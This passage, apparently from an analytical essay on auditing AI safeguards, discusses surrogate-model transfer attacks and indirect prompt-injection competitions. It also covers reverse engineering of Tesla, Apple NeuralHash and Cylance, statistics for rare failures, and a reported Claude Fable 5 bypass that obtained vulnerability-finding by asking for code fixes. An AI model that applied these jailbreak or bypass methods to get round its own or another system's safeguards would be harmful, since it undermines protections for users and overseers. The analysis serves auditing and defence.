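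Small surrogates have been much less useful against leading commercial systems. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested images developed on a 7-billion-parameter model. The new attack raised GPT-5's rate of harmful answers only from 24% to 26%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% to 20%. The researchers attribute the weak result to the difference in size, but they lacked the computing power to test a surrogate as large as the targets. In *JailBound*, published in November 2026, systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest transfer rates. Google's Gemini models had higher rates, but not as high as the most vulnerable open models.

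Attacks that people write may transfer better than those that a program fits to one surrogate. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a competition in which 464 people hid instructions in material that AI agents read, such as emails and web pages. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. But participants could adapt a successful attack for the next model, so part of this apparent transfer may come from further work on the new target.

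In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* introduced an interview with Matt Fredrikson, head of Gray Swan, the company that ran both competitions. The introduction mentions jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but gives no dates, models or success rates, so it could refer to results like those of 2023. The 2026 measurements suggest that an attacker now needs a larger or better-matched surrogate to have much success against the leading systems.

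### The value of one leaked fact

A single fact about the target can help an attacker choose a surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines whether it helps to know that a model is "defended", meaning that its developers built it to resist altered images. The researchers tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Some classifiers sorted small pictures into ten categories (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and others sorted photographs into a thousand (ImageNet). The table shows the share of images the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks.

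| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

In every row, attackers do better on average when the surrogate matches the target. The defended surrogate here is moderately robust, but a more robust one did not reliably produce better attacks. The pattern does not hold for a few individual attacks, mainly the weakest.

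Fenaux and colleagues then used game theory to estimate what the attacker gains from knowing whether the target is defended. In their games, the defender chooses a defended or undefended target, and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate. The attacker wants as many errors as possible and the defender as few as possible. These are the error rates for one strong attack on ImageNet:

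| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the first game, neither side sees the other's choice. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the defender always used a defended target, the attacker would always use a defended surrogate and cause an error rate of 36.41%. The defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended target, because the defended surrogate causes an error rate of only 34.84% against it. But if the defender does this too often, the attacker will switch to an undefended surrogate.

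The best share of undefended targets, q, makes the attacker's two options equally good:

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 21.53%. The attacker then causes a 36.07% error rate with either surrogate. At equilibrium, the attacker uses a defended surrogate about 95% of the time, since using it less often would give the defender a reason to change strategy.

In the second game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The target's error rate would be 58.16% undefended and 36.41% defended, so the defender chooses to defend it. Seeing the choice gains the attacker 0.34 percentage points of error over the first game.

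The gain is small because the attacker could already guess that the target was probably defended. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, the defender does better with a defended target whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the leak doesn't help the attacker. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, the leak helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the leak added nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

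Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, but their result depends on what the defender discloses. In their second game, the defender has to commit to one type of target. A defender could instead announce that it uses undefended targets 21.53% of the time and keep secret which type is in use at any moment. It would lose nothing by doing so, because the attacker does equally well with either surrogate at those odds. The attacker in these games also can't use trial and error. A chatbot subscriber could try attacks from both kinds of surrogate and see which worked better, so keeping the type of target secret would probably protect a chatbot even less. More specific facts, such as a filter's exact rules, could help an attacker much more, but the study did not measure their effect.

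### Surrogates in an audit

Auditors can use surrogates too. An auditor with two weeks of access to a chatbot can spend the month before developing attacks on open models, then try them on the chatbot. Auditors don't need the cooperation of the chatbot's developer to work on open models. Training a surrogate on the chatbot's answers is harder to do independently, because the developer may mistake it for distillation. The developer could instead lend the auditor a smaller model from the same family.

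A badly chosen surrogate can make a system seem safer than it is. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier tests of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error rate, while the best from a defended surrogate added 17.19. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask whether a system is defended. In the image study, at least, even if the developer's answer had leaked to attackers, it would have added about a point at most to the error rate.

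If an attack developed on a surrogate also works on the certified system, then the system has the weakness, but success on the surrogate alone is very weak evidence of that. Zou and colleagues' set of strings worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 2.1% of requests to Claude 2, so an auditor who had tested only Vicuna could not have told which of the two was safer.

An attack that fails on the certified system doesn't prove much either, because a small change may make it work. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all to succeed. The failure may also come from a part of the product that other customers don't use. For example, Claude's chat interface appeared to have an input filter that its programming interface lacked, so an attack that failed in the chat interface might still have worked on a product that a business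 had built on Claude.

Auditors should also check how the attacks in a public set were chosen. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had beaten a Qwen model but no closed model in the competition. An auditor who ran only these attacks on the same closed models would pass every model, even though participants had beaten each one with other attacks. The researchers gave their full data, including 8,648 successful attacks, to the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. They also offer to test models on a larger private set of 2,679 attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, with both institutes as partners. The two institutes may well know more about this type of attack than most attackers do, but a private auditor who relies on the public set knows less than a successful competitor.

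## Leaked and reverse-engineered details

When an AI system runs on something outsiders own, such as a car or a laptop, they can copy the software and take it apart, and the company has no account to ban. They don't have to infer how the system works from its answers, as people who send queries or build surrogates do. Outsiders have taken apart software from Tesla, Apple and the antivirus company Cylance, and found things that regulators, courts or the companies' own experts did not know at the time.

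### A hidden setting in Tesla's cars

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to stay ready to take over, so the car regularly prompts the driver to apply force to the steering wheel. In June 2023, a hacker on the social network X claimed to have found a non-public setting that stops these prompts, and later claimed to have driven 600 miles with it on. According to CNN's *Washington investigates Tesla’s ‘Elon Mode’ autopilot*, he would not explain how he had found it, and CNN could not verify the claim.

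The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021. From June 2022, the investigation expressly covered how Tesla keeps drivers engaged. But on 26 July 2023, NHTSA (2023) wrote to Tesla that it had "recently" become aware of the setting. It asked when and why Tesla had put the setting in customers' cars, how many cars had it, how to switch it on, and whether any car had crashed while using it.

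NHTSA could demand answers under oath, with penalties of up to $26,315 a day for failing to respond. The hacker had no such power, but he knew about the setting, while NHTSA investigated for almost two years without knowing what to ask for. He did not know how many cars had the mode, however. CarExpert's *Elon Mode may be hiding in your Tesla* quotes him as saying that only people with access to Tesla's internal records could know that.

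NHTSA did not name its source. It warned that more drivers might try to activate the setting now that it was public, so the disclosure that informed the regulator may also have alerted careless drivers. Tesla later issued a recall that tightened its checks on drivers' attention, and NHTSA went on to examine the recall's effects. It is hard to credit the hacker with the tighter checks, because the investigation into driver engagement began before his discovery.

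### The missing crash data

The same hacker, known online as greentheonly, later helped the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Tesla over an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot had hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs wanted the "collision snapshot", a package of video and other data that shows what the car detected before the crash. Tesla told them and the court that it did not have it.

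According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its servers for the car's crash snapshot under the identifiers it normally uses for such files. It found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

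The police had held this evidence for about five years without being able to read it. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui in the Washington Post, describes how an investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre two months after the crash. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. In October 2024, greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents on his laptop and found the key data within minutes. The car had marked the data for deletion but had not yet erased it.

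Greentheonly worked for the plaintiffs in this case and got the data on terms Tesla had agreed to, so he was not an attacker. But he used skills he had developed over years of taking Autopilot computers apart without Tesla's help, and an attacker could use the same skills to look for weaknesses.

Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, accused Tesla of years of "deception and misdirection". Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had found Tesla negligent, but saw too little evidence that it had withheld or tried to destroy the data on purpose. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. In a different Florida case, a state judge did find that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded court orders. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of test documents and other material in July 2025, although the orders dated from 2023.

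The snapshot showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away, a distance it would cover in about 1.3 seconds at its speed of roughly 62 mph. This did not settle who was to blame for the Key Largo crash. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned the driver. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over access to the data had probably influenced the verdict significantly.

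Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July, business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla's pending appeal (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Tesla has meanwhile tightened access to its cars' crash data, and greentheonly says he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

### Apple's image matcher

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos customers upload to iCloud, its online storage service. Software on each device would reduce every photo to a 96-bit fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of the known images. Apple had not published NeuralHash, the neural network that makes these fingerprints, but a version of it was already in the operating system.

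NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into 128 numbers, then calculates 96 fixed weighted sums of them. Each positive sum becomes a 1 in the fingerprint, and each negative sum becomes a 0. In this toy version, the network produces only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the fingerprint has three bits.

| Picture | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 2 | 111 |
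| Cat | 1 | −2 | 3 | 101 |
| Cat, slightly altered | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 111 |

The altered cat has the same fingerprint as the dog, a match called a collision. Someone who has the network can calculate which pixels to change to raise *b*. Without the network, even trial and error would be difficult, because Apple designed the system so that it never reveals to a device whether a photo has matched.

On 18 August, a GitHub user published what they said was a working version of NeuralHash. Within hours, someone else had produced a collision, meaning two clearly different images with the same fingerprint, according to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) then tested the weakness systematically in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, using a copy of the network taken from a Mac. They tried to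 give 10,000 photos the fingerprints of unrelated dog pictures and succeeded with about 90%, many with changes that were hard to see. They argue that such attacks will probably always be possible when the model is on the customer's device.

Apple replied that the extracted version was generic and not final, that NeuralHash was not meant to be secret, and that a second, non-public fingerprint on its servers would catch false matches. Apple had described this second check before the collision, in a security review (Apple, 2021) that MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) covered five days earlier. But the first announcement did not include the check, as the security blog Educated Guesswork pointed out.

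Outsiders had therefore obtained one component of a larger system. To frame an innocent person, an attacker would also need fingerprints from Apple's encrypted database and a way to get about 30 matching images into the victim's account. The images would have to pass the second check, which the attacker could not test images against, and fool a human reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, told Vice that an attacker could use collisions only to annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images.

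The threshold of 30 matches mainly protects against accidents. Apple assumed that at worst one photo in a million would match by mistake. A library of a million photos would then contain one false match on average, and if the mistakes were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in 10³². This calculation does not apply to an attacker who makes 30 matching images on purpose, so Apple also needed the second fingerprint and the reviewers.

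Apple had also commissioned assessments from outside experts. *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021) relied on Apple's description of the system and on material Apple had shown Forsyth, a computer-vision professor. He concluded that harmless users were highly unlikely to lose privacy, but he did not discuss deliberately altered images. He also reasoned that people with illegal images could not find out which ones were safe to upload, because the system gives users no feedback. That reasoning depended on outsiders not having the software, and five weeks later anyone could run NeuralHash and see whether an alteration changed a picture's fingerprint. The practical damage was limited, since people could already avoid the scan by turning off iCloud Photos.

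Apple also offered to prove to independent auditors, in a secure room on its campus, that the database contained only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations from different jurisdictions. This would have addressed the serious worry that a government might add political images to the database. But auditors could have confirmed every entry without discovering how easily other images could be made to match.

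Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 and later explained in a letter (Apple, 2023) that it could not scan photos this way without endangering its users' security and privacy. It did not mention collisions, so the reverse engineering may have had little to do with the decision.

NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices. For their 2026 study, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted it from an iPhone and looked for collisions between photos that nobody had altered to match. They found 12 among 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and none in an equally large set of photos without people. The first collision appeared after about 70,000 photos. With an ideal 96-bit fingerprint, it would take about 280 trillion photos.

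Apple's own test had compared 100 million photos with the real database and produced three false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's result shows that an average over all kinds of photos can hide a weakness with faces, which are common both in family albums and in the images Apple wanted to find. Their result does not give an error rate for Apple's planned system, because they compared each face with all the others and had no access to illegal images. Apple told the researchers it had reproduced all their NeuralHash results. As far as they know, no independent evaluation had ever confirmed Apple's accuracy claims.

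### A bypass for antivirus software

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a machine-learning model to score files. In 2019, two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product and found that the model strongly favoured files resembling one video game. According to SC Media, the bias came from Cylance's decision to whitelist some of the game's program files, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

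The researchers copied text from the game into malicious files, which improved the files' scores, just as the word "invoice" helped the spam email past the filter. In the summary reproduced by the AI Incident Database, they report that the method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. They called it a universal bypass, a description Cylance disputed.

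One of the researchers said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up together took about a week. They published on 18 July without warning Cylance, because they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. Cylance found out that day and had a fix by 21 July, according to an advisory that Jonathan Spring wrote for the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws. The published bypass was therefore useful for only a few days against customers who received the automatic update.

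An auditor who had seen the whitelist would have had a reason to test whether malware could imitate the files on it. A standard test with unaltered malware would not have exposed the problem. Asking Cylance for its known vulnerabilities might not have helped, because the company seems to have learned of this one from the researchers' post. The advisory came after that post, so it could not have warned anyone beforehand.

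Work like this may no longer take a week. Elze (2026) argues in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* that language models are already useful for reverse engineering the security products that organisations rely on.

### Hidden instructions and source code of language models

Outsiders usually obtain text or code from the software around a commercial chatbot's model. Subscribers don't have a copy of the model itself, whereas Mac owners have a copy of NeuralHash.

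Hidden instructions are the most familiar example. Users have extracted some through queries, and some developers publish theirs, as Anthropic does for its Claude apps, so auditors don't have to extract them. In either case, the text may show which subjects the operator wants the model to avoid, but not how reliably the model obeys or what a separate filter would block. The operator may also have rewritten the instructions since.

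Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a program on the customer's computer that communicates with a model on Anthropic's servers. The program's source code reportedly became public in 2026. Such code can show how an agent assembles its instructions, which tools it offers the model and when it asks the user for permission, which could help someone plan an attack. It does not contain the model's weights or the filters on the company's servers, and parts of it may be out of date after the next release. An attacker would still have to test any idea based on it against the current product.

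### How far the cases support premise 1

Outsiders discovered facts about Tesla, Apple and Cylance products that the companies had not published, which supports premise 1. There is also evidence beyond the hackers' word, since the Florida court accepted that Tesla had held the crash data, Apple reproduced the face collisions, and Cylance fixed its product.

The cases don't show how often this happens. They are well known because something went wrong and somebody made it public. Nobody has counted the people who took a product apart and found nothing, or the attackers who found a weakness and kept it secret.

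They are also better evidence about products that customers can take apart than about chatbots. For language models, the closest equivalent to NeuralHash is an open model that anyone can download. For closed models, the best evidence for premise 1 is still what outsiders have learned by querying them.

Some officials in these cases had access or could have obtained it. NHTSA could have bought a Tesla and hired someone to examine its software, and the Florida Highway Patrol had the crash computer in storage. They lacked the hacker's skills, or a reason to look in the right place. This complicates premise 3, that auditors are ignorant because of limits set by other parties. An auditor with full access to a chatbot could overlook a hidden setting just as NHTSA did. It would help if auditors asked the developer at the start for a list, signed by a responsible officer, of every setting, account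 type and customer exemption that weakens a safeguard.

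## Why public use finds failures that testing missed

Premise 2 is that many attackers with unlimited time find failures that tests of limited length and scope miss. Part of the case for it is that the public uses a product far more than testers do, so even if a test finds no failures, there may still be thousands after release.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose every use of a chatbot has the same probability p of causing a failure, independently of every other use. An auditor runs n tests and sees no failures, a result that has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

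(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that would mean 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show this. The auditor would need 300 million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure in 100 million uses.

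According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that passes all 1,000 tests could still fail 3 million times in a billion queries.

The rule also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of what users will send. Auditors usually pick difficult inputs, so 1,000 clean results from their tests are more reassuring than 1,000 from random prompts, but the rule then no longer gives a limit for ordinary use.

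### How attackers change the odds

Attackers pick difficult inputs too, and they can keep using whatever works. Suppose one prompt in a million always gets past a chatbot's safeguards. An auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of hitting one. An attacker who finds one can use it every day and post it online. If people copying that prompt make up 0.1% of the next 100 million uses, the chatbot fails 100,000 times, more than three times the limit that the auditor calculated. That limit was correct for the original mix of prompts, which the attacker has since changed.

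Attackers also adapt. If a chatbot refuses one wording and partly answers another, the attacker has learned which to develop further.

Even an attacker who learns nothing can benefit from repeating a prompt, because a chatbot may answer it differently each time. If a prompt works once in 1,000 attempts, sending it 3,000 times gives a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

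### Forecasting failures from small tests

Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures before they happen. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If one prompt works once in 10,000 attempts and another once in 100 million, a test that records only whether the model refused would treat them as equally harmless. Their elicitation probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000, and the pattern of these probabilities across prompts can indicate how effective the best prompt in a larger collection will be.

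In this invented example, an auditor has measured the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts and wants to predict the results for 100,000.

| Rank of the prompt | Chance that it works | Chance as a power of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

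The exponent halves from 8 to 4 between the two measured rows, and the forecast assumes that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. On that assumption, the auditor can expect the best of 100,000 prompts to work about one time in ten, despite having seen no prompt that works more than once in 10,000 attempts.

In general, let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ for large n, where the constants C and k depend on the model and the behaviour. In the example, with logarithms to base ten, C is 32 and k is about 0.30. Taking logarithms again turns the curve into a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and then extend it. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record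 floods.

The researchers tested the method on older Claude models, mainly with requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used a small sample of these to forecast how effective the best prompt in a larger sample would be, then checked the forecast against the actual result. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that extrapolated from the average prompt did so 72% of the time.

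For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's internal probabilities, which customers of commercial chatbots typically don't get. Without those probabilities, an auditor has to send each prompt many times and count the successes. In a smaller experiment, they did this for 10,000 prompts, sampling 100 and sometimes 500 answers per prompt. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

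The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the sample of prompts. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports much worse results on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven language models in that study, the forecast underestimated the chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word. A forecast can be badly wrong whenever real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, and attackers look for such inputs.

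Auditors can also measure rare failures by making them more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity to produce a less safe version, collects harmful answers from it, and corrects for how much more likely the alteration made them. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely in the less safe version, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. This method can give a good estimate from far fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals and covers only the prompts the auditor thought to include.

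### "Nobody can break this" and "somebody broke this"

A company that calls its chatbot unbreakable is making a claim about every possible input. An attacker can disprove that claim with one working jailbreak, but even a large number of failed attacks can't prove it.

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that this difference distorts the research literature. A researcher can publish an attack that breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang classified the works cited in 16 overviews of AI security and counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences and journals, the ratio was 2.10 to 1.

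These counts cover only papers that the overviews cite, and companies often keep their defences secret, so the counts don't measure how much defensive work exists. They are still some reason to be cautious about judging a product by the number of published attacks on it. Zhang points out that researchers often test attacks in conditions that make the threat look worse than it is in practice.

Reports of successful attacks also need checking. In June 2026, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek.

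An auditor can therefore report a successful attack as a fact about the system if others can reproduce it, but a failed attempt shows only that the auditor's search found nothing. How much this result tells us depends on who searched, for how long and for what.

### Competitions and expert hours

Public competitions show how many failures a larger search can find. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition to mislead AI agents with hidden instructions, 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one against every model.

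Competitors have prizes, rules and a deadline, so they are not a random sample of attackers, and some of their successful attacks are variations on the same idea. But a small audit team would still struggle to match the variety of their approaches.

Greater capability alone may do little to shrink the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 competition. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

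AISI measures that strength by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, they had found one in every system they tested. But the time they needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two leading models released six months apart. The experts used a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second, which AISI expects would take a novice far longer.

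The improvement is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), gave jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. An auditor who tested only the better-defended subject would overestimate how well the whole product is defended.

AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in 2026 worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. The earlier test took seven hours, but it concerned biology, which AISI had found to be much better defended than other subjects. The shorter time therefore does not mean that safeguards got worse.

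Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A program may find overnight an attack that takes an expert seven hours to invent, at a cost that depends mainly on the number of queries.

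*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

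That result gives buyers more information than a simple pass because it shows how hard the testers tried. It doesn't mean nobody can break those two models. A criminal group might consider $14,000 a reasonable price, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 had unusually extensive testing before its release on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff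 had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

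The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) says that Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review software for security problems, but produced repairs when they asked it to fix the same software. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate weaknesses in other people's software. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

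Amazon is a customer and partner of Anthropic and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic what they had found, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, during a scheduled call on another subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

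The people who found the bypass were trying to make the model do what Anthropic forbade, as attackers would, but they worked for one of Anthropic's largest investors and reported the result. If attackers had found the technique first, Anthropic and the government might not have heard of it so soon.

#### What Anthropic and the government said

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed that the response was out of proportion. She argued that software defenders need AI to fix flaws in just this way. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter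 calling on the government to withdraw the order.

The government's side comes mostly from unnamed officials, who maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that officials did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would not have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official used the word "recklessness".

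The two sides also disagree about the final hours. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

The technical evidence supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was narrow, though most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose. The order is weak evidence of a serious flaw, because the government had other reasons for distrust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the release. Officials were also unhappy about which foreign organisations had access to Mythos.

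The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had added a filter aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. It had also agreed to address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

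#### How both findings can be true

Anthropic's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the risk of missing a harmful one. An attack can therefore get past the filters without reaching anything dangerous.

| Kind of jailbreak | What it unlocks | Would it disprove "no universal jailbreak exists"? |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests that the filters block mainly as a precaution, or whose purpose is ambiguous | No |
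| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | No |
| Universal | A wide range of harmful behaviours | Yes |

Amazon's bypass was minor by Anthropic's classification. Even if the government was right that it was harmful, it was still narrow, so it didn't contradict the testers' statement that they had found no universal jailbreak. That statement would have been true even if an undiscovered universal jailbreak existed.

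Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. But a customer who heard only that experts had failed to break Fable 5 in thousands of hours could easily have expected no bypasses at all. Along with "no universal jailbreak found", that customer needed a list of the narrower bypasses the testers had found and those they had not looked for.

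The case is weaker evidence for premise 2 than its timing suggests. Amazon's researchers found something within days that was not in Anthropic's public summary of thousands of hours of testing, but the earlier testers may have seen similar behaviour and considered it too minor to report. The Amazon researchers were also a professional team, not a crowd of users, and their technique required no secret knowledge of the system. They seem to have differed from the earlier testers mainly in what they counted as a failure.

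The arithmetic and the competitions are better evidence for premise 2. Anthropic said it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them used it for one minute each, that would total about 1.7 million hours, hundreds of times as long as a test of a few thousand hours. Most would not be trying to break it, but even if only a small fraction were, they could outnumber the testers.

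### Changes after the audit

The Fable 5 that returned on 1 July differed from the system that testers had examined before launch. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A software company that had relied on a June audit would now have more of its ordinary requests answered by that older model.

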